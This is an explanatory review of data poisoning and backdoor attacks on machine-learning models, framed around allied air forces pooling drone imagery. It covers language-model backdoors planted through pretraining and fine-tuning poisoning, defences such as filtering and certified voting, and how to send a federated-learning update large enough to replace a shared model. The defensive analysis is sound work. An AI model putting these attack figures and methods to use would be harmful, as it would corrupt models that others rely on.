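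Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a similar behaviour much earlier, in the web text from which a model first learns language, and needed far more poisoned data. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, a rare string of symbols triggered the backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model on 20% of test prompts. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. With 2,500 documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, the rate was only 1.4%, from a single training run. All their models read the same amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together and their effects cannot be separated.

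*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor attack on some simple models. It also reviews earlier guarantees, some of which weaken as the training set grows, while others hold for a constant but possibly very large number of poisoned examples.

### Five partners and 250 images

Suppose five air forces each hold 200,000 labelled images of aircraft, and an attacker has altered 250 of one force's images. The altered images make up 0.125% of that force's data but only 0.025% of the one million images in a pool shared by all five.

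| | One force, 200,000 images | Pool of five, 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Share made up by 250 altered images | 0.125% | 0.025% |
| Images the attacker needs if number decides | 250 | about 250 |
| Images the attacker needs if share decides | 250 | 1,250 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the training data, an attack that would have spoiled one force's detector spoils all five once the forces pool their data. The attacker can also choose which of the five forces to go through. If the attacker tries all five, and each independently has a 10% chance of letting the images in, there is a 41% chance that the images reach the pool.

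"About 250" can be made more exact. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta:

$$S = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To keep S the same while the dataset grows from 200,000 to one million, the attacker has to keep 0.86^β × ln n the same, and must therefore add

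$$\Delta\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\ln 1{,}000{,}000\,/\,\ln 200{,}000\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)} \approx 0.8$$

poisoned examples. One more image would do it. This should not be taken too literally, since the formula comes from text, the largest dataset behind it had 100,000 examples, and the researchers warn that other formulas fit about as well. But 1 and 1,000 additional images are very far apart, and a formula would have to be badly wrong to close that gap.

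If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, pooling data makes the attack harder. The attacker needs another 1,000 poisoned images, which a bribed labeller or a few staged flights may not be able to supply.

Share does seem to matter when the aim is general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed varying amounts of random poison into the training text of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Perplexity rose by roughly

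$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. A pool that cuts the share to a fifth divides the damage by 5^a. In the simplest theory a is 2 and the damage falls 25-fold. The real exponents were not whole numbers, and in one version of the simplified model that Halder and colleagues solve exactly, a is always below 1, so that a fivefold dilution brings less than a fivefold improvement. (Each comparison kept the total amount of text fixed, so here too more share meant more poison. It is the theory that singles out share.)

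Dilution therefore appears to work against the crudest kind of poisoning, which any proper test would reveal anyway, and to do little against backdoors.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer everything in German, then had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, each in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the copy never answered in German afterwards. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered 72% of Michael's unrelated questions in German, while never answering other users in German.

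Their explanation can be written as simple algebra. A poisoned example has two features that training could connect with German: the task of continuing a list, with weight b, and the name Michael, with weight c. The poisoned lists only require that b + c = 1, because the two features always occur together, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The model then doesn't answer in German when Michael asks for a short story, because that is a different task. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or any German, so training on them pushes b to 0, which leaves c = 1.

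The same happened with images in a small test on handwritten digits. A classifier was trained on 500 examples of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. It then mistook other patched digits for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it made this mistake 60.5% of the time. In the aircraft pool, the other four forces would supply many correctly labelled images of the same drones without the attacker's wing marking, and these could lead the detector to rely on the marking.

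The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weakened the effect. Pallakonda and colleagues found in their own experiment that clean data kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved without the trigger, which makes it easy to catch.

### From chatbots to cameras

Most of this evidence concerns text. Object detectors, which have to find objects in a picture as well as name them, seem harder to poison. According to a survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a backdoor can make a detector overlook an object or report one that is not there. For air defence, overlooking an object would be more dangerous.

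*BadDet+* (2026) compares several such attacks on pictures of traffic signs and finds that no share of poisoned data was enough on its own to make detectors miss objects. The attacker also had to interfere with the training process. Poisoned data could make detectors mislabel objects, but only on two of the designs tested, and only when more than half the training data was poisoned. An attacker could not get that much poisoned data into a military store without the owner noticing.

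A second experiment, *CIS-BA* (2025), is less reassuring. Its trigger is an arrangement of ordinary things, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, and its target is an older detector called YOLOv3. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned data and levelled off above 0.9%, while the detector's normal performance stayed steady. If share is the right measure, 0.9% would mean 1,800 images for one force in the example and 9,000 for the pool. Neither experiment shows whether it is, because both report shares and not the effect of a larger dataset. The gap between 0.9% and 50% probably has more to do with the trigger and the detector than with any general law.

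The make-up of the data also matters. *RPP* (2026) studies image datasets where some classes are much rarer than others, and found that when the imbalance was extreme, poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough for an attack success rate above 95%. Military data tends to be imbalanced in this way, with many images of common drones and few of a new type. If only one of the five forces has met a new drone and holds 2,000 images of it, altering 250 of them poisons 12.5% of the pool's images of that drone. The other forces' 800,000 images do not lower that share, because none of them show the new drone.

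### What filtering catches

Developers filter training data before they use it, though much of the filtering has nothing to do with poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on websites and followed the comments through a standard pipeline for web text. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality:

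$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The filters removed most of the poison, but also most ordinary comments, only 7.2% of which passed. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

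Filters for poisoned data usually compare images that have the same label. A model turns each image into a list of numbers, much as the feature extractor φ does in the aircraft detector. The filter then removes lists that lie far from the others with their label or form a small cluster of their own. This catches crude poison, such as a picture of a truck labelled "helicopter".

The filter also removes clean data that is unusual, and pooling makes this worse. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a test on captioned pictures that contained no poison. The filter wrongly removed 5% to 10% of the data when it all came from one source, but 20% when three sources were mixed equally. One of the three lost 41% of its pictures, while another lost less than 6%. At the 20% rate, the million-image pool would lose 200,000 clean images in the search for 250 poisoned ones, and most of the loss could fall on a partner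 whose cameras differ from everyone else's.

Filters work much better once someone has found a few poisoned examples by hand. With two confirmed examples and a balanced sample of clean ones, the method in *SAGE* (2026) found most of the remaining poison and discarded only about 200 clean images. When the clean sample was not balanced across classes, the method needed about five confirmed examples and discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. Because it needs confirmed examples, it is more useful for removing the rest of the poison after a discovery than for detecting poisoning in the first place.

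Targeted poison can pass inspection because it doesn't have to look unusual. In staged footage, the disguised drones look exactly like the harmless type named in the label. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary technical prose, and one of their triggers was a plain folder name. Clarke and colleagues' poison would be even harder to catch, because the backdoor formed only after the 5,000 poisoned lists were combined with the clean ones. An auditor would have found no German in the poisoned lists, or in a model trained on them alone. If each partner inspects its own contribution before handing it over, one poisoned this way could pass and still create a backdoor in a model trained on the pooled data.

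Backdoors are also harder to detect when the poisoned share of the training data is low. The detectors in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which look for signs of a backdoor in a trained model, generally found more when the poisoned share was higher. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples while detection depends on their share, adding clean data would make the attack harder to detect without weakening it. This is only a suspicion, because the detection tests did not vary the size of the dataset.

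When an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, a filter seems useful even if it misses many of them, although Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly everything. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, and the attack failed with 100. An attacker can send more documents, but would need to send 2,500 to get 250 past a filter that catches 90%. A compromised labelling firm could manage that, but a single labeller might not. Limiting how much data any one source may contribute would help for the same reason, though it is no guarantee if the whole source is corrupt.

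### What later clean training removes

Developers often train a model further on data they trust, which may undo some of the damage. How much it undoes depends on whether the new data contradicts the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that a language-switching backdoor faded slowly during further training on ordinary clean text, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. In a fine-tuning test with all the poison at the start, about 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Correcting the behaviour directly took far fewer examples. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in an open model called Pythia. But defenders can only write such examples if they know what the backdoor does.

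Larger models lost one kind of planted behaviour more easily than smaller ones. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, that needed no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

By contrast, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in their 4-billion-parameter model persisted through clean training. With the folder name as the trigger, the model produced the malicious command on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, again counting any success in 32 attempts. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the final figure was 13.1%. One likely reason backdoors can outlast general preferences is that a general preference can show in any answer, so ordinary training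 has many chances to overwrite it, whereas a backdoor stays idle until the trigger appears. An air force that retrains a suspect detector on its own clean images may well repair a general weakness, but it is much less likely to remove a backdoor unless some of those images happen to show the trigger with the correct label.

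## Training on several partners' data when one partner is compromised

The five air forces in the earlier example pooled their images into one large file, and the detector learned from that. They could also have recorded which force supplied each image. If one force is corrupt and a fixed share of the data is therefore corrupt, a learner without that record can't guarantee an error below a certain level, however much data it gets. The record can remove this limit, provided that most of the partners are honest and see much the same things.

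### One file with no source labels

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the limit for a single mixed dataset. In their model, an attacker with unlimited computing power replaces each training example with probability α. A learner can be sure of an error rate below ε only if

$$\alpha < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

and neither more examples nor a better algorithm gets around this. A detector that must be right 90% of the time can tolerate about 9% corrupt data. If one of five equal partners is corrupt, α is 0.2, and no method can guarantee an error below 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

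The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose there are two rare types of drone, A and B. In the first world A is hostile and B is friendly, and in the second it is the other way round. In the first world, A makes up 10% of the genuine hostile images. The attacker replaces one hostile image in eleven with a picture of B. A tenth of the remaining ten-elevenths show A, so A and B each make up one eleventh of the images labelled hostile. The attacker also replaces one friendly image in eleven with a picture of A, and in the second world does the same with the types swapped. The two datasets are then identical, however large they are. The learner has to guess which type is hostile, and in one of the worlds its guess gets 10% of hostile drones wrong.

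Real data will seldom suit an attacker so well, but the worst-case result has stood for decades. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the share of corrupt examples as essentially a lower bound on the error in several models of attack.

### Comparing the partners with one another

Suppose five partners each estimate how often a certain heat signature belongs to an attack drone. Four honest partners measure 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and a corrupt one reports 0.10. The mean is 0.752, which is well below every honest estimate. The median, or middle value, is 0.91. The median stays between 0.91 and 0.92 whatever number between 0 and 1 the corrupt partner reports, but the mean can range from about 0.73 to 0.93.

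*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea from a single number to a whole model. In its setting, N partners each supply m examples drawn from the same distribution. An attacker who knows all the data and the learning algorithm then rewrites all the data from a share α of the partners. The learner knows that fewer than half of the partners are corrupt, but not how many or which ones.

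The learner starts by comparing the partners in pairs. It takes a candidate model h, measures its error on partner i's data and on partner j's, and notes the gap. The discrepancy between the two partners is the largest gap that any candidate model produces:

$$d(S_i,S_j)=\sup_{h}\left|\hat R_i(h)-\hat R_j(h)\right|$$

The learner keeps a partner's data if it is close to the data of at least half of the other partners, and trains on all the data it keeps. Honest partners pass because their data comes from the same distribution, so their datasets become more alike as they grow. A corrupt partner can pass only if its data is close to that of at least one honest partner, because there are too few corrupt partners to make up half of the others. Every model then scores about the same on the corrupt partner's data as on honest data, so including it does little harm.

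Let s(n) be the most by which a model's error on n honest examples is likely to differ from its true error. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most

$$2\,s\big((1-\alpha)Nm\big)+6\alpha\,s(m)$$

The first term is the usual error from learning from a limited amount of honest data, and the second is the error the attacker adds. In common cases s(n) shrinks like 1/√n, so both terms go to zero as each partner supplies more data, and the 25% floor no longer applies.

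Konstantinov and colleagues read this as encouragement to cooperate, because an honest partner can do better in the pool than alone even if some of the others are malicious. They limit this claim to "reasonably small" α, which matters for small alliances. A partner that trains alone has a guarantee of 2s(m). Leaving out logarithmic factors, the pool's guarantee is about 2.2s(m) if one of five partners is corrupt, which is slightly worse, and about 1.3s(m) if one of ten is. These guarantees are upper limits, so the five may still gain in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

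Extra partners lower the first term of the bound, but if the corrupt share stays fixed, the attacker can still keep the error above α/(8m) in at least one case in twenty, however many partners join. If each partner sends ten images (m = 10) and a fifth of the partners are corrupt (α = 0.2), this floor is 0.25%. The floor falls as each partner sends more images, so a few air forces with large collections are in a better position than many drone crews who each send a handful.

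The theorem is also about average error, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. Suppose the corrupt force alters only 250 of its 200,000 images. That can change any model's error on the force's data by at most 0.125 percentage points. Honest partners would differ by chance by about 1/√200,000, or 0.22 points, so the comparison would not reveal the attack. The algorithm would treat the corrupt force's data as honest, and the detector could still learn to ignore a marked aircraft. Konstantinov and colleagues also leave computing time out of their analysis, and in practice nobody can try every possible neural network on every pair of partners.

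### What merging throws away

In the heat-signature example, the median can't screen out the corrupt partner's data once someone removes the source labels. Suppose each partner's estimate came from 100 records, each marked 1 for an attack drone or 0 for something else. The honest partners sent 90, 91, 92 and 93 ones, and the corrupt partner sent 10. The merged file has 376 ones among 500 records, and there are no longer five separate estimates from which to take a median. If an analyst shuffled the file and cut it into five piles of 100, the false records would be spread across every pile, so each pile would contain about 75 ones and the median would be about 0.75.

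Konstantinov and colleagues prove the general version. If a learner merges the data first, then even with a robust training method there are cases where its error exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

with a probability of more than one in twenty. For one corrupt partner in five this is 3.1%, however much data there is. The attacker here is no stronger than the one whom the partner comparison defeats. The learner has simply lost the information that some of the data came from people the attacker never reached.

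Engineers at a central store can therefore do damage when they clean the data, if they remove the name of the source along with other details that might identify a unit. They can preserve secrecy by replacing the name with a stable code such as "source 17", because all these methods need is a way to tell which records belong together.

What to count as a source is less obvious. If five honest air forces all used the same corrupt contractor to label their images, grouping the data by air force would put the contractor's work in every group, and the comparison would find the groups in perfect agreement. Each record needs a code for the labelling firm, and preferably for the camera or collecting unit, so that engineers can group the data in more than one way. An attacker who can register as several contributors can also defeat the method by becoming the majority.

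### When honest partners differ

Even honest air forces collect different kinds of data, because one flies over desert and another over snow, with different cameras and against different drones. Everything above has assumed that honest partners' data is alike.

Suppose that three honest partners measure 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and a fourth, which operates in the Arctic, correctly measures 0.60. A fifth partner is corrupt and reports 0.88 to stay close to the majority. A rule that accepts only reports within 0.05 of at least half of the others excludes the Arctic partner and keeps the corrupt one. The accepted reports average about 0.90, but the four honest partners average 0.83. Almost all of this error comes from excluding the Arctic partner, because the corrupt report moves the average by less than 0.01. A looser rule would keep the Arctic partner, but the corrupt partner could then report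 0.60 as well.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out the price of such differences for a simpler task, which is to learn how often each of several categories occurs. An air force might want to know how often each type of drone appears. Honest sources may differ from the true frequencies by up to η, and a share α of the sources may send anything at all. With m observations per source, no method can reliably get the error below

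$$2\eta+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2m}}$$

even with infinitely many sources. For η = 0.05, α = 0.2 and m = 200,000, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.0003. More data from each partner wears down the attacker's term and leaves the cost of honest differences where it was. Qiao and Valiant also give a method that reaches this limit up to a constant factor, but they prove it only when fewer than one source in 900 is corrupt, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of categories. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) took up the search for a faster one.

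Even without an attacker, differences between partners' data can increase the number of examples needed for training. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) studied a learner that uses k differing sources to produce a classifier for each. Unless it learns each source separately, the number of examples it needs to reach an excess error of ε grows like k/ε², whereas learning from one source can need only about 1/ε. At an excess error of 1%, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples per source instead of 100.

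The newest limits for differences and corruption together come from Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*. They consider a model with d parameters and honest partners that typically differ by h. Up to a constant, the worst-case error in estimating the best parameters for the partners as a whole is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{Nm}}+\sqrt{\alpha}\,h+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}$$

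The middle term does not shrink as data accumulates. With one partner in five corrupt (α = 0.2), √α is about 0.45, so the attacker can turn a good part of the ordinary difference between partners into error. The attacker can do this because nobody can tell a false report from an honest partner's report of unusual conditions.

Tian and colleagues also find that several popular defences, including those that score each partner and drop the outliers, are less accurate than they could be. In the worst case, corruption adds α√(d/m) to their error instead of α/√m, which is a hundred times as much for a model with d = 10,000 parameters. This is probably because an honest partner's small random errors, spread over thousands of parameters, add up to a considerable distance from the centre. A corrupt partner can be equally far from the centre with all of its error in one harmful direction. Tian and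 colleagues look for directions in which the partners are more spread out than chance would explain, and remove partners that contribute most to the spread. They also fit a separate version of the model for each partner, so that a partner with unusual conditions can fall back on its own data. Their proofs assume that the loss curves smoothly towards a single minimum near the right answer, which is rarely true of a neural network.

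A small set of trusted data would ease the problem. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) describes earlier work on "semi-verified" learning, in which a few examples known to be genuine help a learner use a dataset that is mostly corrupt. The air forces could take and label these images together, in the Arctic as well as the desert.

### An attack that works on any pooling scheme

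Source labels don't give complete protection, even in the hands of an ideal learner. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved that some attack succeeds to a degree against every method of learning from several parties. Choose any bad outcome, such as a detector that misses one particular aircraft, and let μ be the probability that it happens without an attack. An attacker who controls a share α of the parties, and a share p of the data that each of them sends, can raise that probability to

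$$\mu^{\,1-p\alpha}$$

Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing the aircraft. If the attacker fully controls one of five partners, the chance rises to 0.05^0.8, or 9.1%. If the attacker controls only half of that partner's data, the chance is 6.7%, and if the attacker fully controls two partners, it is 16.6%.

The attacker can poison the model using only correctly labelled examples. An earlier draft, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), describes how the attacker chooses among genuine examples, favouring those that make the bad outcome more likely given what the other partners have already sent. Checking each image against its label would therefore not reveal the attack.

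This is consistent with Konstantinov and colleagues. When honest partners resemble one another and have plenty of data, a large average error is very unlikely without the attack and remains unlikely with it. A chance of one in a million becomes about one in 63,000. The attack is more useful against cases that were already doubtful, such as a blurred aircraft at the edge of the camera's range. It has no effect when μ is zero. A detector trained on honest data will practically never learn to obey a secret wing marking, so the theorem has little bearing on backdoors, for which an attacker would use false labels anyway.

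### Separate models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) replaces the single model with several. It divides the training data into partitions that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. A hash of each example determines its partition, so an attacker can't move other people's examples between partitions. The models then vote on every new image.

Adding or removing a training example affects only one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose that 51 models vote on an aircraft, and 41 call it hostile while 10 call it friendly. Fifteen changes to the training data could at worst make the vote 26 to 25, which would still be hostile. The system can compute this guaranteed number of changes, called a certificate, for each image it classifies. The certificate holds for any poison, whether or not the defenders find the poison. Altering a training image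 counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one image and adding another.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report how many changes could be made to the training data with the vote still guaranteed to be correct on at least half of the test images.

| Training images | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
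|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

A model can learn digits from a few dozen examples but needs more for photographs, so with too many partitions the photograph models become so poor that their certificates shrink as well. Aircraft in thermal video are probably closer to the photographs. The results are much better if the images are trustworthy and only the labels may be false, as with a bad labelling contractor. Each model can then train on all the images without labels and use only its own share of the labels. With this method, 1,000 models withstood 392 false labels on the photographs with 89.0% accuracy.

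Voting also makes pooled data protect against poisoning, which it doesn't do in ordinary training, where the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. Since k models can withstand at most about k/2 changes, it takes at least 1,000 models to withstand 250 altered images. With 1,000 models, one air force could give each model only 200 images, but the pool of five could give each 1,000. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

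If the images are labelled by source, a simpler division is to train one model on each air force's data. A corrupt force then controls one vote out of five, whether it poisoned 250 images or all 200,000, and can decide the result only when the honest models are split. But each model loses the benefit of the other forces' images, and if only one force has encountered a new drone, the other four models will outvote the one that recognises it.

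Unlike the guarantees on average error, voting protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data.

Recent work has made the method more practical. The basic certificate assumes that one bad example ruins a whole model, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, for sufficiently wide networks. With robust models, a few partitions gave stronger guarantees than a very large number, and in some cases dividing the data did not preserve the robustness that a single model already had.

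In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to a language model that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one processor ran all the models in turn, though enough processors in parallel would remove the delay. A drone in the last seconds of an attack does not have time to run the models in turn, or room for the processors needed to run them in parallel.

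The defence can also work against attacks larger than those it is guaranteed to stop. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker let an attacker manipulate 10% of the training data, far more than the certificates for 20 models cover. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time in the worst case for a single model, and voting cut this to 5.7%.

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, and if that model had contained a backdoor, every copy could have inherited it and voted the same way.

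## Sharing without a central store

Comparing partners' datasets is easiest when one party holds them all, but allies often won't allow that. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) gives two reasons: a slow satellite link can't carry large amounts of surveillance data, and the data may be too sensitive to hand over. Partners can instead leave the data where it is. "Federated" can refer to either of two ways of doing this, which have different weaknesses.

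In a federated catalogue or data mesh, data leaves its owner when a user fetches it. In federated learning, owners send only model updates to an aggregation server, which combines them.

| | Federated catalogue or data mesh | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the owner | Data that a user has requested | Model updates |
| What an intruder at one partner can read | That partner's data, plus anything its accounts may fetch from others | That partner's data and the shared model |
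| What the intruder can change | That partner's data, and through it every model trained on it | That partner's update, and through it the shared model |
| What remains a single target | The index and the identity system | The aggregation server |

An attacker who controls the index can direct users to an altered copy of a dataset without touching the owner's store. The identity system controls who may fetch what, so an attacker with an administrator's stolen credentials could open many owners' stores at once. In federated learning, the aggregation server sends out the model that everyone uses, so an intruder there can replace the model and doesn't need to corrupt any partner.

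A catalogue also stops being distributed when training begins, because a developer who wants to train a detector on five air forces' images has to fetch them all to one place. That temporary store is smaller than a permanent one, but it contains exactly the images that a poisoner would want to alter.

### The argument for a data mesh

In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) argue that defence ministries should take control of battlefield data from private companies but not store it centrally. They recommend a data mesh instead and compare four approaches in an appendix.

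| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data warehouse | Engineers check and clean data before it goes in | Expensive, and a poor fit for video and other unstructured data |
| Data lake | Takes in large amounts of any kind of data | Mixes levels of sensitivity and can fill up with disorganised data |
| Data fabric, a layer of catalogues and automatic record-keeping over existing stores | Users can find data and see where it came from | No agreed definition |
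| Data mesh | The people who know the data look after it, with no central bottleneck | No agreed definition |

The comparison is a little uneven because Kot and colleagues examine the drawbacks of the two central designs at length and say little about those of the other two. Partly because much of the evidence is classified, they base their recommendations on published policies, known systems and ethical principles, so their security claims rest on argument rather than measurement.

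Kot and colleagues claim that spreading data over several domains makes a large breach less likely and limits the damage from an attack. This is convincing for theft, as long as the domains don't all depend on one identity system, but less so for poisoning. They want everyone to treat the data that each domain publishes as the authoritative truth in its area. That makes it clear who is responsible for errors, but if someone corrupts a domain, everyone will treat its false data as authoritative.

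They also criticise data lakes because drones, satellites and human sources may give conflicting accounts of the same event. Such conflicts are a nuisance for a commander in a hurry, but they are also one of the few signs that could reveal poisoned data. A mesh could preserve these conflicts if its catalogue listed competing sources instead of a single official one.

Kot and colleagues concede that a warehouse is better for quality and security. All data passes through the same preparation step, where engineers can enforce standards or remove details that would expose a secret collection method. A mesh leaves most of this work to the domains, so the checks are only as good as those of the least careful team. The Pentagon had this problem with Advana because it left checks on non-financial data to the systems that sent it.

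A second claim is that a mesh has two layers of control, one local and one central. Two layers help if they check different things. But if the central team only enforces formats and access rules, it won't catch a false label that the domain missed.

### Australia's federated architecture

Australia has chosen a federated design, and its officials give mostly practical reasons. *Defence Australia puts data at core of national security* (Shilovsky, 2026), a report on a panel with the defence department's chief technology officer, Nasa Walton, explains that aircraft, vehicles and ships produce so much data that copying it all is impractical. The department therefore connects the systems that hold the data and delivers what decision-makers need.

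The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Data Strategy 2.0* (2024) sets out a shift to a data mesh, in which custodians with the relevant expertise govern each data domain within "broad, centre-led boundaries". Users reach the data through the OneDefence Data Platform, which links separate sources and provides catalogues, search, access and analysis. Governance is more federated than access, since all users go through this common interface. An attacker who took over the interface could probably do much of the same damage as one who took over a central store.

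The strategy includes a partial remedy called zero trust, under which systems check each request for data and don't trust a user merely for being inside the network. This should limit what an intruder can do with one stolen account, but it would not stop a custodian from publishing false data.

The department also wants to generate data once and use it many times without copying it. This saves space and prevents versions from diverging, but it also means that many users depend on the same dataset. If someone corrupts a record, there may be no independent copy to compare it with.

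### Federated learning with three partners

Federated learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to every partner.
2. Each partner trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. Each partner subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, which is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

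In the notation of Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, the last step is

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\nabla_{i,t}, \qquad w_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_j |D_j|}$$

where G is the shared model, t the round, ∇ᵢ the update from partner i, and |Dᵢ| the amount of data that partner i holds. A partner with twice as much data has twice the weight.

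Suppose that partners A, B and C hold 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 images, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One parameter of the shared model currently stands at 1.00. After local training, A wants to raise it by 0.10, B by 0.20 and C by 0.15. The server computes

$$0.5(0.10) + 0.3(0.20) + 0.2(0.15) = 0.14$$

and the parameter becomes 1.14.

Suppose an attacker controls C and wants the parameter to be −1.00, a change of −2.00. A and B together contribute 0.11, so C sends −10.55 and the server computes 0.11 + 0.2(−10.55) = −2.00. C can do the same to every other parameter and so replace the whole model. A smaller weight doesn't prevent this, because C can send a larger number. *GuardFed* (2025) cites Blanchard and colleagues' general result that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one malicious participant.

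C can also increase its weight by lying about how many images it has. The server can't check the number, so if C claimed 160,000 images instead of 40,000, its weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

In practice C wouldn't know that the others were about to contribute 0.11. But honest updates shrink as training nears its end, so an attacker can ignore them and still come close to the result it wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on this in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). Their attacker trained a model with a backdoor, enlarged the update so that it would survive the averaging, and adjusted the training to make the update look less abnormal. According to the summary in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in a model that predicts the next word of a text.

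### Replacing the average

The obvious defence is a rule that limits how far a single extreme number can move the result. The median of 0.10, 0.20 and −10.55 is 0.10, which is close to the 0.15 it would have been if C had been honest. A trimmed mean removes the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest, where m is the number of partners that may be compromised. With three partners and m = 1, only the middle value remains, so the result is the median.

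The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, whereas Krum, a rule by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. For each of the n updates, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others, where m is the number of compromised partners to tolerate, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. With three partners and m = 1, n − m − 2 is zero, so there are no distances to add up. Krum needs more than 2m + 2 partners, so an alliance that wants to tolerate one compromised member must have at least five.

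If two more honest partners join and send 0.12 and 0.15, Krum can be applied to the one parameter in the example. It selects the update of 0.12, which has the lowest total, 0.0013. C's total is over 200.

Norm-bounding is simpler. The server shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size and then averages as usual. With a limit of 0.5 and the original three partners, C's update of −10.55 becomes −0.5. C can still cancel nearly all of A and B's progress in that round, but it can't take over the model.

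These rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on classifying small photographs, with 1,000 participants whose data differed.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
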